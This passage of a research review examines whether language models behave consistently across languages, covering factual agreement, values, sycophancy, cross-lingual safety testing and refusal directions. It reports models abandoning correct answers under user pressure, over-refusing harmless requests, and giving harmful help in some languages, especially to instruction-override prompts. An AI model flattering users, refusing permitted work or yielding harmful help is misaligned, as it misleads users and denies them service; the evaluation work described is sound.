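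A model that always chooses option A gets a perfect κₚ score of 1 for consistency across languages, because the formula assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the options. Fleiss's kappa avoids this problem by accounting for how often the model picks each option. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) adapts it for comparing many languages at once.

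The full version of κₚ also uses the probability of every option, so it counts uncertainty as disagreement. Suppose a model always gives the right answer a probability of 50% and the two wrong ones 45% and 5%. Comparing these probabilities with themselves gives a κₚ of only 0.13. A score between two languages therefore needs to be compared with the scores between paraphrases within each language.

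Mishra and colleagues applied the measure to eight open models with up to 14 billion parameters, using translated exam questions in 20 languages. Larger and more accurate models had higher corrected agreement, and agreement was higher in science and mathematics than in the humanities. Models also agreed more with themselves across languages than with other models in the same language. These results held with other measures, including one that corrects for models favouring certain answer options. They suggest that knowledge and errors depend more on the model than on the language of the question.

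Diskind and colleagues separate consistency from accuracy in another way. When they had the model answer through thirteen languages and take a majority vote, the share of matching answers between languages rose from 49.8% to 74.1%. They then calculated how often the original answers matched when both, one or neither was right. At the new accuracy, those rates would give 68.1%, so about three quarters of the rise came from higher accuracy. The rest is expected, because every question then draws on the same thirteen languages.

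More agreement between languages isn't always an improvement. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that some medical tests use Spanish doctors' answers as the correct ones in every language, without asking doctors elsewhere. If medical practice differs between countries, a model that adapts its advice may be marked inconsistent.

### When documents in two languages disagree

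Current models often answer from documents they have retrieved rather than from memory. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models by giving each one a Wikipedia article in English and the article on the same subject in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. They used only facts more recent than the model's training data and questions it got wrong without the articles, so stored knowledge is unlikely to explain the results.

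In one condition, the fact appeared in the article in one language but not the other, such as in Korean but not in English. The five larger models, including GPT-5.5, used the fact about equally well whether or not the question was in the same language as the article containing it. Three small open models did 12 to 18 points better when the languages matched.

In the other condition, the researchers changed the fact in the English article so that the two articles conflicted. The models then strongly tended to follow the article in the language of the question, so someone asking in Korean and someone asking in English would get different answers from the same two documents.

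Here the model has all the information in both languages, and the language of the question affects which source it follows. Further training reduced this preference by up to 61.5%. Ki and colleagues argue that the model should tell the user about any conflict that can't be resolved from the documents, whichever language the question is in.

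## Testing whether values, advice and honesty stay the same across languages

Many questions about values have no agreed answer, so a model's answers could easily reflect the texts it learned from in the language of the question. Chinese and English writers tend to give different advice about family, work and authority, and a model trained on both might give more typically Chinese advice in Chinese. Some experiments find such a shift, while others find that models express nearly the same values in every language.

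### Studies that find a shift

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave psychological tests to GPT-4 and to ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. The tests covered two ways in which psychologists describe Chinese people as tending to differ from Americans. One is being more interdependent, which means giving more weight to relationships and group norms and less to personal goals. The other is being more holistic, which means explaining behaviour more by the situation and less by personality, and relying less on formal logic. Each model answered each measure 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese. Both models gave more interdependent and more holistic answers in Chinese.

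*A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes tasks that models answered differently in Chinese and English. When they picked a pair of circles to represent a person and a relative or colleague, they chose pairs that overlapped more if the prompt was in Chinese. Another task asked them to judge the argument that all things made of plants are healthy, cigarettes are made of plants, and so cigarettes are healthy. They were more likely to accept this logically valid argument in English. Language also affected practical advice. When choosing a slogan for an insurance company, in Chinese the models leaned towards one about the customer's family, and in English towards one about the customer alone.

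The researchers told Dolan that the effects were medium to large by the standards of behavioural science. Those standards can mislead when the subject is a model. The usual measure, Cohen's d, is

d = (difference between the two averages)/(standard deviation of the answers),

and psychologists commonly call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In a study of people, the standard deviation reflects how much individuals differ. When one model answers the same question 100 times, it reflects only the randomness of sampling, which can be tiny, and so a trivial difference can produce a large d.

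*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* tested newer versions of the same two model families, GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, again with 100 runs per condition.

| Measure | Chinese prompts | English prompts | d | Matches the human difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining behaviour by the group | 3.05 | 2.93 | 0.34 | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour by the individual | 4.68 | 4.74 | 0.23 | Yes |
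| Pairing things by relation (seagull and sky) | 7.10 | 7.04 | 0.03 | No difference |
| Objects mentioned when describing a picture | 10.06 | 10.90 | 0.36 | Reversed |
| How often it would ideally feel excited | 4.12 | 4.52 | 0.93 | Yes |
| How often it would ideally feel calm | 4.72 | 4.93 | 0.92 | Reversed |

The ratings for calm differ by only 0.2 points on a scale that ends at 5, although d is 0.92. Ratings for both excitement and calm were also higher in English, even though Americans value excitement more than Chinese people do and calm less. That looks more like a generally enthusiastic tone in English than like American values. ERNIE's tendency to explain behaviour by the individual changed with the language, but GPT-4o's did not.

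Moral judgements differ more between languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) asked 13 open models whether actions in moral dilemmas were permissible. People had judged the same dilemmas separately in each of six languages. The models' agreement with those people, measured by weighted F1 (where 1 is perfect), was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

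The models matched English speakers' judgements in English far better than Hindi speakers' judgements in Hindi. It isn't clear that values are the reason. On a test where each of two answers is correct half the time, a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.33, so the score of 0.32 in Hindi may mean that many models could hardly do the task.

The written justifications varied less than the verdicts. They relied mainly on consequences in five of the six languages and on duty in Hindi. This part of the study covers only Qwen3.5-27B. A second model classified the justifications, and 40 of them were checked by hand.

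### Studies that find little difference

In *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2025) used 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. Some came directly from the survey and others were requests for advice. Human translators put them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, and Piper asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each question three times in English and in each of the other five languages.

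The models' answers were very similar across languages. In every language, they strongly disagreed that a son's education matters more than a daughter's, although many people around the world would agree. When a woman wrote that her husband had hit her during an argument, the models told her in every language that it was not her fault. They advised a parent who disapproved of a gay son to listen and be supportive, in Arabic and Chinese as well as in English.

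DeepSeek was an exception on political protest. It helped a user reassure a sister who was worried about the user attending a demonstration against new labour laws. It did this in both English and Chinese, but in Chinese it also consistently tried to talk the user out of going. ChatGPT gave advice on protesting in both languages.

Three runs are enough to notice a large, consistent difference like this, but not to rule out a moderate one. Even if a model agrees with a statement three times out of three in English and never in Hindi, the most extreme result possible, Fisher's exact test (a standard test for small samples) gives p = 0.10. So no single question could show a statistically significant difference between two languages. The evidence for sameness comes from seeing the same pattern across many questions, especially those on which people in different countries disagree.

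Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, challenged Lu, Song and Zhang. They point out that the original tasks had only 4 to 12 items each, and that repeated runs can't make up for having so few items. They wrote 30 to 60 items for each of four main experiments, ran them on eight newer models, and found no overall effect of prompt language.

Their results don't rule out an effect of language. The effect was statistically significant in seven of the 32 combinations of model and experiment, where chance alone would produce one or two. None of the seven were in the logic experiment, and different models were affected in the other three. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average, as those on Claude and Gemini would have in Jeripity Venkata's test of advice.

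One of the four experiments also has a serious flaw as a replication. Sun and Wang told the models, in both languages, to explain people's behaviour as an "average Chinese person" would. Lu, Song and Zhang had already found that a similar instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so this instruction would tend to remove the difference the experiment was meant to test.

### Answers that shift without matching the speakers

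A model's answers can vary between languages without moving closer to what the speakers of each language think. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) used 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages to measure how far each answer moved from the model's own English answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much closer that brought it to the answers of people surveyed in the same language. In another condition, the model predicted how a person from a named country would answer.

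| Model | Shift, language only | Movement towards speakers, language only | Shift, predicting | Movement towards speakers, predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 | 0.261 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 | 0.209 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | +0.012 | 0.238 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | −0.034 | 0.255 | +0.034 |

Changing only the language changed the answers, but for three of the four models they moved slightly away from those of the language's speakers. Some of this movement is probably noise. The total of 21,008 answers implies one for each combination of question, model, prompt and country, so the study can't separate an effect of language from ordinary variation between runs.

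The prediction results show that the models have some information about what people in each country believe, but they mostly don't adopt those beliefs when someone writes to them in that country's language. Even when predicting, GPT-5.4 closed only about a fifth of the gap between its English answers and people's actual answers.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini how justifiable various actions are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), in the languages two international surveys had used to ask people the same thing. The results depended on the subject. On tax cheating, bribes and fare dodging, the model's answers were close to 1 nearly everywhere, and harsher than people's. On abortion, divorce and homosexuality, they clustered around the range typical of Western countries. On political violence, they differed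 more between countries than people's answers did.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a difference. Averaging over 100 runs can reveal a shift of a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, while Piper was looking for differences in advice that a reader would notice. A model could easily shift by a tenth of a point and still tell every parent to support a gay son, so both findings can be true.

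The age of the models may matter too. Lu, Song and Zhang used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, and Sun and Wang found no individual-attribution effect in GPT-4o. But Sun and Wang changed both the models and the test items, so we can't tell which change mattered. Age is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Jeripity Venkata found small effects of language in models from 2025 and 2026.

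The type of question also affects how much the wording matters. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested ten American and Chinese models with five wordings of each task. Scores on a values questionnaire varied by 9.3% on average between wordings, compared with 2.5% for decisions in concrete scenarios. A paraphrase baseline is therefore even more important for questionnaires than for scenarios.

Piper, however, found more variation in answers to open questions than to agree-or-disagree ones. Her agree-or-disagree questions often produced the strongest possible answer, which leaves little room for a shift. Open questions leave more room, but their answers also vary more by chance. In one answer in Chinese, ChatGPT put good manners first among the qualities to encourage in children, which seems to fit Chinese culture. But DeepSeek consistently put tolerance and respect first in Chinese. Piper concluded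 that it is easy to invent a cultural explanation for random variation.

Translation can also create differences. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* reports that models rated humans above AI on emotional perceptiveness in English but not in Chinese. The Chinese phrase means being considerate of others rather than sensing what they feel, so the models may have been answering a different question. Ratings of intrinsic worth also differed somewhat between the languages, even though a check had found their wording equivalent, so bad translation doesn't explain all the differences.

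### The language of reasoning

Piper suggests another reason for the similar answers. When she used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a chat window, it reasoned in English and then translated its conclusion, and other models may do the same.

This may explain some of the uniformity in reasoning models, but probably not all of it. GPT-4o normally answers without writing its reasoning first, and its advice was also very similar across languages. Piper also sent most of her questions through the companies' APIs, where Claude may not have reasoned in writing.

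Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they varied the language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning separately. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model's verdict was against the parents when the dilemma and the reasoning were both in English, but in their favor when both were in Chinese. Across all 13 models, switching both to Chinese made verdicts more lenient by 1 to 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

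Reasoning language also mattered about twice as much as input language on a second set of 1,048 dilemmas from Chinese sources. The effect of reasoning language varied widely by model, changing the share of harsh verdicts by more than 20 percentage points for ERNIE 4.5 and by less than 3 for Claude Sonnet 4.

Li and colleagues argue that the models become more lenient in Chinese without changing their moral priorities. They ranked considerations such as harm, loyalty and fairness by how strongly each predicted a model's verdicts. The rankings in different language conditions had an average correlation of 0.88. Swapping three pairs of neighbours in a ranking of seven considerations would give about the same correlation, so the priorities were similar but not identical. Even if the priorities stay the same, a change in severity can reverse the advice a user receives.

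It is less certain that Chinese norms cause the leniency. The models' Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as their English reasoning, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. The leniency may therefore come from less thorough reasoning.

Making a model reason in a weaker language can also make it worse at the task. In *MET* (2026), forcing the small model Qwen3-4B to reason in the user's language lowered its moral reasoning score by an average of 2.17 points. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found that a model trained to reason in Japanese scored lower than a comparison model on moral questions written in Japanese and on questions translated from English. The paper attributes the lower scores to a general loss of social judgement, caused by extra training that was mostly on mathematics, coding and logic.

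Reasoning in English also has drawbacks. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reason better in English than in the language of the question, but they sometimes mistranslate the question before reasoning about it. A user who doesn't read English also can't check the reasoning.

A test of values therefore needs a comprehension check in each reasoning language, just as a spatial test needs one in each input language. If reasoning in Hindi also makes a model misread simple stories, a change in its moral judgments is weak evidence about its values.

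### Sycophancy and honesty

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) say in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* that research on it has been almost entirely in English. They also point out that a model may change its answer under pressure because it gives way or because it never knew the answer. To tell these apart, they first asked multiple-choice questions without pressure, then objected with lines such as "Most people disagree with that answer. Are you sure?"

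The table shows results on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The "gave way" columns count only questions the model had first answered correctly.

| Language | Qwen 2.5 7B, right at first | Qwen 2.5 7B, gave way | GPT 5.4 mini, right at first | GPT 5.4 mini, gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70% | 64% | 79% | 26% |
| French | 61% | 46% | 80% | 24% |
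| Russian | 63% | 39% | 73% | 16% |
| Spanish | 65% | 30% | 77% | 19% |
| Chinese | 63% | 22% | 77% | 20% |
| Japanese | 60% | 10% | 76% | 23% |

Qwen abandoned right answers six times as often in English as in Japanese, although it knew slightly more of the answers in English. The gap is far too large to be chance. So a model can know more answers in a language and still abandon them more often, and English is not always the language in which a model behaves best. GPT 5.4 mini's rate varied much less between languages. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned about half of its right answers in every language.

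The gap could partly reflect how the objections were worded, since a sentence that sounds insistent in English may sound milder in Japanese. Giving way also sometimes helped. When the models changed a wrong first answer, the new answer was right 40% to 45% of the time.

Telling the models to translate the question into English and reason there reduced the rate at which they abandoned right answers by 16 to 34 points. Telling them to reason step by step, without mentioning English, worked nearly as well. The English instruction reduced the rate by at most 3.5 points more, and for Llama on one dataset it reduced the rate by five points less. Qwen also abandoned right answers most often in English. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reasoning before answering.

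Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) tested opinions instead of facts in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*. They gave three older models 353 opinions on abortion, atheism, climate change and feminism, and counted how often each model agreed.

| Language | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21% | 45% | 36% |
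| Chinese | 8% | 18% | 43% |
| English | 3% | 18% | 11% |
| French | 12% | 18% | 43% |
| Portuguese | 6% | 10% | 2% |
| Spanish | 4% | 25% | 35% |

These differences are large, but they are weak evidence about sycophancy. The prompt attributed each opinion to "one of my friends", so agreeing with it didn't necessarily mean agreeing with the user. A better test would present opposite opinions as the user's own and check whether the model agreed with both.

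Gemini agreed 35% of the time in Spanish and 2% in Portuguese, and culture is also an unlikely explanation for this gap. Each language had a single prompt template, translated by GPT-4o, so a quirk of wording could have affected all 353 answers in that language.

Neither study measures deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something that its own information contradicts. A wrong answer on TruthfulQA may be an honest mistake, and a model that gives in under pressure may have been unsure. A test of deception across languages would first have to show that the model has the right answer in each language, and then give it the same reason to mislead in each. The questions that Pokharel and Agrawal asked without pressure could serve as the first step. But their six languages all have a lot of training text, so even the sycophancy results may not hold for languages with less, such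 as Swahili.

### Whether a model should adapt its values

Piper argues that models should keep their values constant. She thinks a model is right to say that a daughter deserves higher education as much as a son, and that it should not give a sexist answer to please people who hold sexist views. She also values a model that keeps people everywhere in a single shared reality. She accepts that her own society's values aren't neutral, but argues that training out one set of biases only introduces another.

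The main worry on the other side, raised by Vicario and colleagues, is that a model whose moral positions differ from a population's could shift public opinion. Lu Doris Zhang, a researcher on the GPT and ERNIE study, gives an example in MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025). Many people in Singapore and Malaysia use English, and if English answers lean towards individualism, they may absorb that value without noticing.

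Zhang's example is a good reason to worry about influence, but it also counts against adapting values to the language of the prompt. Adapting to English would give a Singaporean answers based on American values, and a bilingual user would get different moral advice depending on which language they typed in. Speakers of a language disagree even within one country, so a model that adopted the majority's view would side against everyone else.

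Adapting to what users say about themselves avoids some of these problems, but it risks stereotyping them. GPT-5.4's advice followed the country users said they came from, whichever language they wrote in. Jeripity Venkata calls this "sycophancy to stated identity". The label is fair if the model assumes that an Indian user must want collectivist advice, but not if it only takes account of how the user's family is likely to react.

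A model's answers can differ between languages because the words differ in meaning. In cases such as "knowing how" to ski, Mizumoto and colleagues see a conflict between staying consistent across languages and using words as ordinary speakers do. A model that follows each language's usage in these cases hasn't changed its principles.

The same is true of advice that depends on circumstances. A woman whose husband has hit her needs the number of a helpline in her own country, and the law that protects her may also vary by country. Whether the model blames her for the violence should not depend on these differences. A reasonable rule is that advice may change with the facts of the user's situation, such as the law, the danger and the help available, but the model's judgement of right and wrong should stay the same if only the language changes.

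This rule applies to DeepSeek's advice about the protest. Protesting is riskier in some countries than in others, and the model may have inferred from the use of Chinese that the user lived in China. A researcher could check by stating the user's location in the prompt and varying the language.

| Stated location | Question in English | Question in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | Helps the user prepare | Should be the same as in English |
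| Shanghai | Warns of the legal risk | Should be the same as in English |

If the advice depends only on the user's city, the model is responding to circumstances. If it still discourages a user in Paris from protesting when they write in Chinese, the language itself is changing the advice, and the risk of protesting in China can't justify that.

The case for keeping a model's values the same across languages is strongest on issues like violence and equal rights. It is weaker on questions like how much weight an adult should give to a parent's wishes about marriage. Reasonable people within every country disagree about that, and a model that always recommends independence takes a side. It could instead explain the considerations and ask what matters to the user, and do this the same way in every language.

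## Testing whether refusals hold across languages

Hardly anyone thinks a model should explain how to poison a relative in one language and refuse in another, so a difference between languages on requests like this is a fault. By contrast, people can reasonably disagree about how much a parent's wishes should count. Differences in refusal are easy to measure badly, because a reply that isn't a refusal may be dangerous, harmless or gibberish.

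### Matching harmful and harmless requests

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. A test can detect it only if the harmless requests resemble harmful ones, since almost any model will answer an obviously harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) uses templates to produce both kinds. A language model replaces the dangerous words in an English request with a labelled blank, translates the rest, and fills the blank in the target language. For an invented example, take "How do I get [item] through airport security?" The model being tested should refuse if the item is "a knife" but help if it is "insulin". Some versions use a group, institution or event from the speakers' own country.

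Someone still has to check that the harmless versions are harmless. Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts to judge a sample of requests in 11 languages, with each expert working in a language they spoke natively or fluently. The experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because a softened version still sounded harmful. A model that refused exactly the requests these experts objected to would therefore seem to over-refuse on 35% of the sampled "harmless" requests. The check used only one or two experts per language, so it can't show whether the labels are less accurate in some languages than in others.

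Native speakers also find problems caused by translation. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test in ten languages by AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada. They translated more than 6,000 prompts from English, partly by machine, and had native speakers check them. Machine translation into Cantonese kept slipping into Mandarin. The Canadian team also found that some prompts meant to test misuse did not describe misuse under Canadian law, so even an accurately translated prompt may not test what it was meant to test.

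A model can refuse a request without explicitly saying so. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a direct "no", which speakers may find impolite. In Cantonese, they sometimes advised the user against the plan or described a lawful alternative without mentioning the request. Searching for phrases like "I cannot" would miss these replies, so Vij and colleagues recorded separately whether the model refused and whether its reply was acceptable, meaning relevant and safe.

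### Why a refusal rate is not enough

The figures in this table are invented.

| Language | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests that got harmful help | Harmless requests refused | Requests understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 5% | 4% | 98% |
| Tamil | 95% | 5% | 45% | 97% |
| Swahili | 60% | 38% | 4% | 96% |
| Hausa | 60% | 6% | 4% | 50% |

The model refuses harmful requests as often in Tamil as in English, but it also refuses nearly half of the harmless ones in Tamil. It is therefore much worse at telling the two apart in Tamil, and a Tamil speaker with an ordinary question about medicine often gets no answer.

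The model refuses at the same rate in Swahili and Hausa, but for different reasons. In Swahili, it understands the requests and helps with many of the harmful ones. In Hausa, it understands only half of what it reads, and most of its replies that aren't refusals are useless. The low rate of harmful help in Hausa is therefore not a safeguard and could easily rise as the model's Hausa improves.

A simple comprehension check is to show the model each request and ask which of four summaries matches it. This also works for harmful requests, because the model can choose a summary without helping with the request.

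### Errors by the graders

Tests with thousands of replies in dozens of languages usually use a language model to grade the replies. Vij and colleagues had people grade replies that a model had also graded, and counted how often the people and the model disagreed.

| Language | Disagreement between people and the model grader |
|---|---|
| English, Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
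| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The type of prompt partly explains this order, because outside English, people and the grader disagreed most about prompts that try to override the model's instructions, and the Cantonese test left those out. The amount of training text doesn't explain the order, since disagreement was higher in French than in Swahili.

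The grader and the human reviewer disagreed most often over replies that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one example, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model explained what a test would need and recommended legal advice. The grader accepted the reply because of the warnings, but the human reviewer rejected it because the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

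Errors like this can hide a difference between languages or create one. Suppose that 30% of replies are unacceptable in both English and Japanese, and that the grader never rejects an acceptable reply. If it misses 10% of the unacceptable replies in English and 60% in Japanese, it will report rates of 27% and 12%. The model will look more than twice as safe in Japanese, although the true rate is the same in both languages. These figures are invented, but they imply disagreement of 3% in English and 18% in Japanese, similar to the rates in the joint test.

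Researchers can correct for this if people grade a sample in each language. The corrected share of unacceptable replies is

u = (o − f)/(1 − m − f),

where o is the share the grader reports, m is the proportion of unacceptable replies it misses and f is the proportion of acceptable replies it wrongly rejects. For Japanese, this gives 0.12/(1 − 0.6), or 30%. Using the English values of m and f for every language would defeat the purpose.

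Human grades aren't perfect either. Reviewers in the joint test sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Most languages also had few reviewers, so one strict reviewer could make the model look less safe in that language.

### What recent tests have found

Research from 2023 found that safeguards were weaker in low-resource languages than in English. More recent results are less uniform.

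The joint test covered Gemma 2 and Mistral Large, two open models from 2024. The report calls them Model A and Model B without saying which is which. Human graders judged an average of 85.1% of Model A's replies and 73.7% of Model B's acceptable. Other languages mostly scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of it. The gap also appeared in Mandarin and Japanese, which have a lot of training text.

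Safeguards were weakest against prompts that try to override the model's instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies to only about half of these prompts. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best language for Model A and 14 points below the best for Model B. The choice of model could matter more than the language. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points on the same kind of harm.

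These results come from one run per language, so some of the smaller gaps may be chance. For example, replies in English and Cantonese often differed, but the models were as likely to give an acceptable reply only in English as only in Cantonese. Random variation between runs would produce the same pattern.

Neuwinger and colleagues tested newer open models in up to 60 languages. Their main evaluation set starts from 200 requests in HarmBench, an English safety test. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got harmful help and the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused.

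| Model | Harmful help, original English | Harmful help, translated | Harmful help, with local references | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
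| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 25.1 |

A developer who tested Olmo only on the English requests would have seen no failures. Llama did worse on the English requests than on the translated ones. So a model's English result doesn't predict whether it will do better or worse in other languages.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave almost no harmful help, but it refused nearly a third of the harmless requests. Many of those refusals may have been reasonable, given the doubts about the "harmless" labels. Qwen3.5-27B was just as safe and refused only 3.5% of the harmless requests, though it refused 17.0% of a second harmless set. An over-refusal rate therefore depends heavily on which harmless requests the researchers choose.

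The comparison between English and translation also reflects differences in wording, because the English column uses the original requests and the translated column uses refilled templates and paraphrases. On the second set, paraphrasing alone raised the rate of harmful help by up to 3.7 points. Gemma's rate on that set was 0.8% in English and 3.2% in translation, a difference that wording could explain. Paraphrasing didn't have this effect on the HarmBench requests, and Olmo's increase of 13.7 points is too large for wording to explain.

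With the wording held constant, models gave harmful help about equally often whether requests used local or generic references. But fewer than half of the requests that failed with at least one kind of reference failed with both, so a test that only translates English requests would miss some failures. Testing each template only once would also miss about half of the templates that led to harmful help at some point.

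All these replies were graded by one language model from the same family as GPT-OSS-20B, which may have biased the grades in GPT-OSS-20B's favour. Two graders from another model family agreed with the direction of the main results on a sample of 5,000 replies.

### Results for deployed models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The test requests cover 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy. On claude.ai, the company's consumer site, a system prompt gives the model standing safety instructions.

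| Claude Fable 5.1 | Harmful requests that got no harmful help | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Through the API, no system prompt | 94.67% | 0% |
| On claude.ai | 99.53% | 0.34% |

Each figure combines all seven languages, but we can still work out how large a gap between languages it could hide. If each language supplied a seventh of the requests and every failure on claude.ai occurred in one language, that language would still have a rate of 96.7%, since 7 × 0.47 is about 3.3. The API figure could hide a much larger gap, since six languages at 100% and one at about 63% would give the same average.

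A gap that large is unlikely. *Section 8*, an online summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences among the same seven languages. That model gave no harmful help for 97.84% of harmful requests and refused 0.06% of harmless ones, but it failed on more than a quarter of requests about illegal drugs. Requests about illegal substances also account for most of the drop between Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a similar pattern. In these models, the subject of a request seems to matter more than which of the seven languages it is in.

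All seven languages have a lot of text online, so these results provide little evidence about Swahili, Telugu or Hausa. For the strongest models, poor comprehension probably isn't the main risk in the larger of these three languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports that Claude Fable 5.2's capability score in Swahili is 99.2% of its English score. But a model can know Swahili well and still fail to apply its safety training to requests in Swahili.

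### A shared internal signal

To test whether languages share a representation of harm, researchers average the network's activity over many harmful requests in each language and subtract its average activity over harmless ones,

r = average(harmful) − average(harmless).

The result is a direction in the network's activity, often called the refusal direction. If it carries a general signal of harm, the directions from English and German requests should have a cosine similarity close to 1, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular.

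*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) computed the signal from English requests and tested whether it also controlled refusals in other languages, then repeated the test with signals from German, Chinese and Thai. The signals were roughly parallel, and a signal from any language in which the model reliably refused also worked in the others. But harmful and harmless requests were often less clearly separated outside English, so a shared signal can still be much weaker or less reliable in some languages.

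Only one of the 14 languages in that study, Yoruba, is clearly low-resource. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, October 2026) added Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian; Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia; and Tajik, which is close to Persian but uses the Cyrillic alphabet. All the new results come from one open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

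Ivanova measured how well the network separates harmful from harmless requests with the silhouette score. For one request, this is

s = (b − a)/max(a, b),

where a is its average distance from requests of the same kind and b its average distance from those of the other kind. A request that is 4 units from its own kind and 5 from the other scores 0.2. Averaged over all requests, the score is near 1 when the two groups are far apart and near 0 when they overlap.

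| Language | Harmful requests not refused | Separation inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

The model refuses less often in languages where the two kinds of request overlap more, except that Bashkir and Tajik are in the opposite order. Five languages are too few to establish a general rule. An ordering at least this close to a perfect match or a perfect reversal would occur by chance about one time in twelve.

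The Belarusian signal was similar to the English one and affected refusals in the other languages tested, although only weakly in Bashkir. The Bashkir signal was almost perpendicular to the English one (a similarity of about −0.01) in the layer where the English signal is clearest. Ivanova concludes that the signal is universal only among languages in which the model is at least partly aligned, and that signals from Bashkir and Tajik have no reliable effect in any language.

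The last part is too strong. On Ivanova's scale, where 1 is the largest possible effect on refusals and 0 is none, the Tajik signal's published scores are 0.63 in Belarusian, 0.30 in English and 0 in Tajik itself. The signal seems to contain some of the shared signal, but it has no effect in Tajik, where the model hardly refuses anyway.

The method also partly determines the conclusion. If a model seldom refuses in Bashkir, the difference between its activity on harmful and harmless Bashkir requests can't contain much of a refusal signal. We should therefore expect the finding that only well-aligned languages yield a working signal, whether or not the model has a separate representation of harm for Bashkir.

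The table's scores come from layer 30, but the Bashkir signal resembled the English one most in layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal in layers 20 to 25. Requests that overlap at layer 30 may be easier to separate at other layers. A fairer comparison would choose the best layer for each language using one set of requests and measure the separation on another set.

Ivanova also strengthened the English signal while the model processed requests in the other languages. The share of harmful requests it failed to refuse fell from about 25% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse in Bashkir and Tajik, but the signal to do so is often too weak. Ivanova doesn't report how the model treated harmless requests under the same conditions. If it refused those too, it became more cautious but no better at recognising harm.

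### Three ways a refusal can fail

| Failure | What the replies show | What the network's activity shows |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't understand the request | It fails the comprehension check, and its replies are often off topic | Its activity doesn't reliably distinguish what the request is about |
| It understands but doesn't recognise the harm | It summarises the request correctly and helps without a warning | Harmful and harmless requests overlap |
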